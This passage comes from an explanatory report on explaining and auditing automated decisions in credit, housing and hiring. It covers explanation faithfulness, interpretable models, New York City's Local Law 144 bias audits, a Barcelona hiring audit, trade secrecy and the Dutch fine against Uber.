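The frontier models did much better, but they averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Arunkumar V reran three of them with more reasoning effort, and they reached 78% to 93% on these cases. An agency that uses a small model to save money would expose its applicants to far more failures. Asking for every applicable rule raised the rate for 14 of the open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, but made the explanations longer.

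The test behind these rates is also lenient, since an explanation can pass without specifying the change that works. When 13 of the models wrote explanations for the applicant, their advice worked exactly as written in only 8% to 56% of them. The cases are artificial combinations of facts, so none of the rates measures how often real applicants get bad advice.

Checking that the reasons are true does not catch explanations that fail to give recourse. Language models acting as judges rated more than 80% of the explanations highly for correctness, but those ratings barely distinguished the explanations that gave recourse from those that did not. The best judge distinguished them almost perfectly when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. An agency that has its rules in software could also use that software to test the change an explanation proposes before sending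 the letter.

### What makes an explanation faithful

Shanklin and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves for a particular input. Researchers have devised many tests of this, which can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A test of sufficiency keeps only the listed features and checks whether the result still holds, while a test of comprehensiveness removes them and checks whether the result changes. The letter about the family's assets would do well on sufficiency, because the assets alone justify a refusal. It would do badly on comprehensiveness, because the family would still be refused for owning the home.

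Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that the measures are too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the tests conflict because a list of features does not make a definite claim, and that the purpose of the explanation can often determine what the claim should be. They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices and illustrated by comparing a refused applicant with a very favorable profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using a profile close to the approval line instead, because a notice should show where the applicant fell short of qualifying.

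The purpose of an explanation doesn't fully determine how to rank the factors. Splitting a joint effect among them avoids counting it twice but can hide an important error, as in the credit-use example. Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would reveal that error, but would give no weight to the family's assets or its home, since correcting either one alone changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues don't say which ranking to use. For a person looking for a mistake, a letter that lists all the factors involved is probably safer than either ranking, even if it is longer.

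### Justifying the decision instead

Górski proposes justifying decisions instead of explaining models. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not describe their own brain activity. Górski argues that a bank should do the same for a refused borrower by setting out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument connecting them to the decision. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they were designed for developers and give consumers nothing they can use.

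*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this complaint. The researchers showed legal experts several kinds of explanation of a credit decision, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. If specialists in law and AI struggle with them, most borrowers will too.

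Under Górski's proposal, a bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why its model refused the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues warn that a lender could give an innocent reason when the real ground was a protected characteristic such as race. The Court of Justice also requires an account of the procedure actually applied. A justification in plain legal terms would be a real improvement for borrowers, but someone still has to check it against the model.

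### Interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on models that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features, such as credit records. On this view, a lender should use a model that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a simple points system.

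This would solve part of the problem. Anyone with access to the model could calculate the true reasons, and a suitably simple model would not approve someone at 66% credit use and refuse them at 55%. But the applicant would still need access and a good letter. The public housing rules are completely readable, but the language model still left out the reason that would lead to the second refusal. The logistic regression results show that simple models can also leave people without recourse. The most complex model in those experiments left more people with no way to qualify on the HELOC data (53.1%, against 22.2% for logistic regression), but fewer on the Give Me Some Credit data (11.5%, against 15.6%).

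### Tests on people

Most of this evidence comes from datasets, artificial cases and experts. Arunkumar V used language models as simulated readers, and Cheon and colleagues did not test their letters on borrowers. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos did run user studies in 2025, which Arunkumar V summarises. When a refusal had a single reason, a plain list of reasons helped people obtain recourse as often as a counterfactual explanation did. Counterfactual explanations may therefore add little for applicants in simple cases.

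Interactive explanations, the goal of one FAI award, could be more useful when the thresholds are irregular, because applicants could see the effect of a change before making it. Researchers would need to test whether applicants can use the tool, much as researchers in the juvenile justice project plan to test their explanations on young people and their families.

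## Can outsiders check whether a system does what its deployer says?

Few affected people can tell whether the notices and letters they receive from a deployer are accurate. CK's credit agency, for example, sent her a score suggesting very good credit after its own rating had led to her being refused a phone contract. A deployer can also be mistaken about software it bought from another company. Since each applicant sees only her own result, she can't tell whether the system turns down people like her more often than others. In an audit, someone other than the team that built the system examines it against a stated standard. How much the audit reveals depends on the auditor's access.

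### Levels of access

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit test cases that differ in one respect and compare the results | How the deployer uses the results on real people |
| Records of past decisions | Compare how real groups of people fared at each stage | Why the system scored anyone as it did, and anything nobody recorded |
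| The model, its data and the staff | Rerun decisions, look for errors in the data and ask staff how they use the output | Whatever staff forget or conceal |

According to Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026), Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than a model's outputs. They want auditors to see inside the model and learn how the organisation developed and uses it. Few laws give auditors that much, and the best-known audit law does not specify any level of access.

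### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and then calculates an impact ratio for each group:

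impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job. The tool selects 36 of the women (18%) and 60 of the men (30%), so the impact ratio for women is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer may publish the 0.6 ratio and keep using the tool.

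A rejected woman who finds that ratio learns that the tool selected women at a lower rate than men, but not what score she got, whether the score relied on a mistake in her file, or whether she would otherwise have had the job. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected 24 more of the 164 women it rejected, but she can't tell from the ratio whether she is one of those 24. She wouldn't learn much from a good ratio either, since a tool that picked people at random would score close to 1.

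According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit can omit some historical data, such as certain time periods, as long as the summary discloses this.

An audit in Barcelona found gaps that an overall ratio would have hidden. Barcelona Activa, a city agency, searches a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing firm Eticas, analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Overall, men and women did about equally well. But the ratio for women was 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs, and 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55. Both are close to the 0.8 threshold, and the data did not include candidates' qualifications, so the gaps might not be due to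 unfair treatment. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. An auditor can't calculate a ratio for a group with no candidates, and New York's audits don't cover age.

Galdón-Clavell could not tell how much of these results came from the platform and how much from the agency's staff. TalentClue's matching logic was secret even from Barcelona Activa, the staff kept no record of the keywords they searched for, and nobody recorded which candidates the search left out. If a candidate had asked why she never appeared in searches, the agency could at best have guessed.

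### When an employer posts nothing

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers for what Local Law 144 requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, but the study can't show that, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test in three situations, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out:

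1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including human judgment.

The law covers an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and each of two interviews 30%, but not one that weights all three equally, even though the score could still decide who gets the job. Only the employer knows the weights, and it is the first to judge whether the law covers it. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has one that falls outside the definition or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell, who cites their study, describes the 5% as a share of "covered employers", but outsiders can't know which employers are covered.

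The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. By Galdón-Clavell's account of the study, 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios, but the tools they cover may well be better than average. Applicants also get little from these audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on the same study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

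Requiring every large employer to state whether it uses an automated decision tool, and how much weight it gives the output, would remove most of the ambiguity. If an employer's statement were false, a regulator could then prove it.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement and called this approach "ineffective". The department had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and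 the public posting. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its limited resources justified relying on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. These refusals matter more to applicants than most of what it accepted. People can't complain about a tool they have never heard of, so an employer that illegally fails to give notice also makes a complaint less likely. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are obeying the law.

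The Comptroller has also looked at the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city relies on its agencies to report the tools they use. Auditors often start from lists of self-reported tools, so they may miss a tool that an agency leaves out.

### Audits without the deployer's help

Researchers can sometimes test a product without anyone's cooperation. Rhea, Markey and colleagues did this in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction in AI hiring* (2022) with Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer a job applicant's personality from a résumé or social media profile. They gave each tool versions of the same person's material that differed in ways irrelevant to the job, and compared the scores. This tested the tools' stability, since a tool can't be measuring personality reliably if such differences change a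 person's score. The researchers could not check accuracy because nobody knows an applicant's true personality score.

Both tools failed on important points. Crystal often gave different scores to the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI persistently linked applicants to other data about them, often incorrectly. An incorrect link is the same kind of mistake as a stranger's eviction appearing in a tenant's file. These findings are more useful to a rejected applicant than an impact ratio because they give her grounds to question the score itself. But she would still need to know that the employer had used one of these products, which an outside test can't show.

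The FAI program funded a Carnegie Mellon University project on audits by ordinary users. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people look for harmful behavior in algorithms. People's own experience of bias strongly influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted the results, and discussing the results with others helped them understand what they had found. Carnegie Mellon researchers later built WeAudit, a system that guides users through an audit of generative AI. In a three-week trial, it helped users notice possible harms and describe them in a form developers could act on.

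This work shows that people without technical training can find problems that experts might not think to look for. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) examines whether the largest disparities are the ones people most want addressed. But people can only audit a system this way if they can use it. Anyone can try a public image generator, while a refused tenant has no way to run test applications through the screening company's model. She could compare results with other applicants only if they knew that the same company had scored them all.

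### The case for secrecy

Deployers often say that they can't open their systems to outsiders because applicants would game them or competitors would copy them. New York City's school officials have given both reasons for not disclosing how the city's school-assignment lottery works, according to Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026). Cofone and Strandburg treat such secrecy as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which deployers and developers (the agents) should act for the public (the principal) but may serve their own interests instead. Secrecy may protect a good system, but it also hides bias and careless design, so they argue that deployers should not decide what stays secret.

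They define gaming as making oneself look more eligible than one is, and argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of it only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the deployer wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something applicants can change.
3. The change is cheap enough to be worth making.
4. The change improves the score without making the applicant more eligible or making the score a more accurate reflection of their eligibility.

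Stuffing a résumé with keywords from the job advertisement meets all four conditions, so an employer has a fair reason to keep its keyword list secret. Paying off a debt to get a better tenant score fails the last condition, because the applicant really is a safer tenant afterwards. Correcting a false eviction record also fails it, because the score becomes more accurate. Applicants also can't game their age, the model's training data or the goal its designers chose. The risk of gaming therefore justifies much less secrecy than deployers tend to claim, and hardly any secrecy about the information people need to seek recourse or correct errors.

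Trade secrecy is harder to dismiss. Its main public benefit is to encourage companies to invest in new products by stopping competitors from copying them for free. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this reason doesn't apply when a government builds its own system, and is weak when it pays a company for a custom one, since the price already covers the cost of development. The reason is strongest for products sold to many customers, such as the tenant score. Even then, they argue, a company can usually disclose the characteristics of its training data and the main design choices without giving competitors the benefit of its investment.

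One proposal is to begin with facts that neither reveal secrets nor help people game the system: how often it is wrong, in which direction and for which groups. A strong disparity would create a presumption in favor of further disclosure, which the deployer could try to rebut. This is a sensible order, but error rates can be hard to obtain. A landlord never finds out whether a refused applicant would have paid the rent, and Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically track what happens to candidates after it shortlists them. In such cases a regulator would have to start by comparing decisions across groups, which shows a disparity but not whether the decisions were wrong.

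### Confidential access for auditors

A deployer can also show the sensitive details only to an auditor. Cofone and Strandburg suggest this for the parts of a system that applicants could game, and the EU's highest court has taken a similar approach to trade secrets, which companies must show to an authority or a court. Confidential access resolves most objections to disclosure, and it can reveal more about a system than any published document.

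The drawback is that affected people must trust an examination they can't repeat. In New York the employer commissions the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year, and the Comptroller found potential violations in areas including auditor independence. Funders can also narrow an audit. The Barcelona audit's funding terms restricted it to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell identified possible privacy and governance risks but did not quantify them. Someone like the refused tenant would have more reason to trust an auditor whom a public body chose and paid, and whose scope and method were public, even if the model stayed secret. She would still need a way to put her own case to that auditor, because a system that passes an audit can be wrong about her.

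### The Uber decision

Regulators can demand evidence that a company would not give a researcher. On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a €824,990,000 fine against Uber over software that suspended drivers' accounts. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

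The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary from October 2026, reports two findings about the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's software deactivated drivers without human involvement when it flagged them for suspected fraud or their ratings were too low, which broke the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects. Uber also did not sufficiently inform drivers about automated decision-making. Drivers could hardly have proved the lack of human involvement on their own, since a suspended account looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved the suspension.

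The second finding is less specific. The summary cites Article 13 of the GDPR, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. That suggests the problem was general notice more than the explanation of individual suspensions. However, Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* cites a report by the news service MLex that the authority also found that the reasons given to drivers lacked enough detail to understand or challenge. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that neither side had published the full decision when the fine became public. The decision confirms that drivers had a right to be informed, but other companies can learn little from the public summary about what a sufficient notice or explanation would contain.

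The fine is not final, because Uber has appealed. Uber denies that its software ever permanently deactivated anyone's account without human review. It calls the fine disproportionate because, by its count, only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations.

A newer EU directive on platform work is clearer about what drivers should get. It requires that a human make any decision to suspend or close an account, and that the platform give its reasons and normally answer a request for review within two weeks. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law.

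The Uber drivers had some advantages over most affected people. They knew at once that they had lost their accounts, there were enough of them to complain together, and they had expert help in seeking data about the decisions from PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group. Even so, the fine came about six years after the complaint, and it does not compensate them. The group's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, said it was preparing a class action to seek compensation, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.
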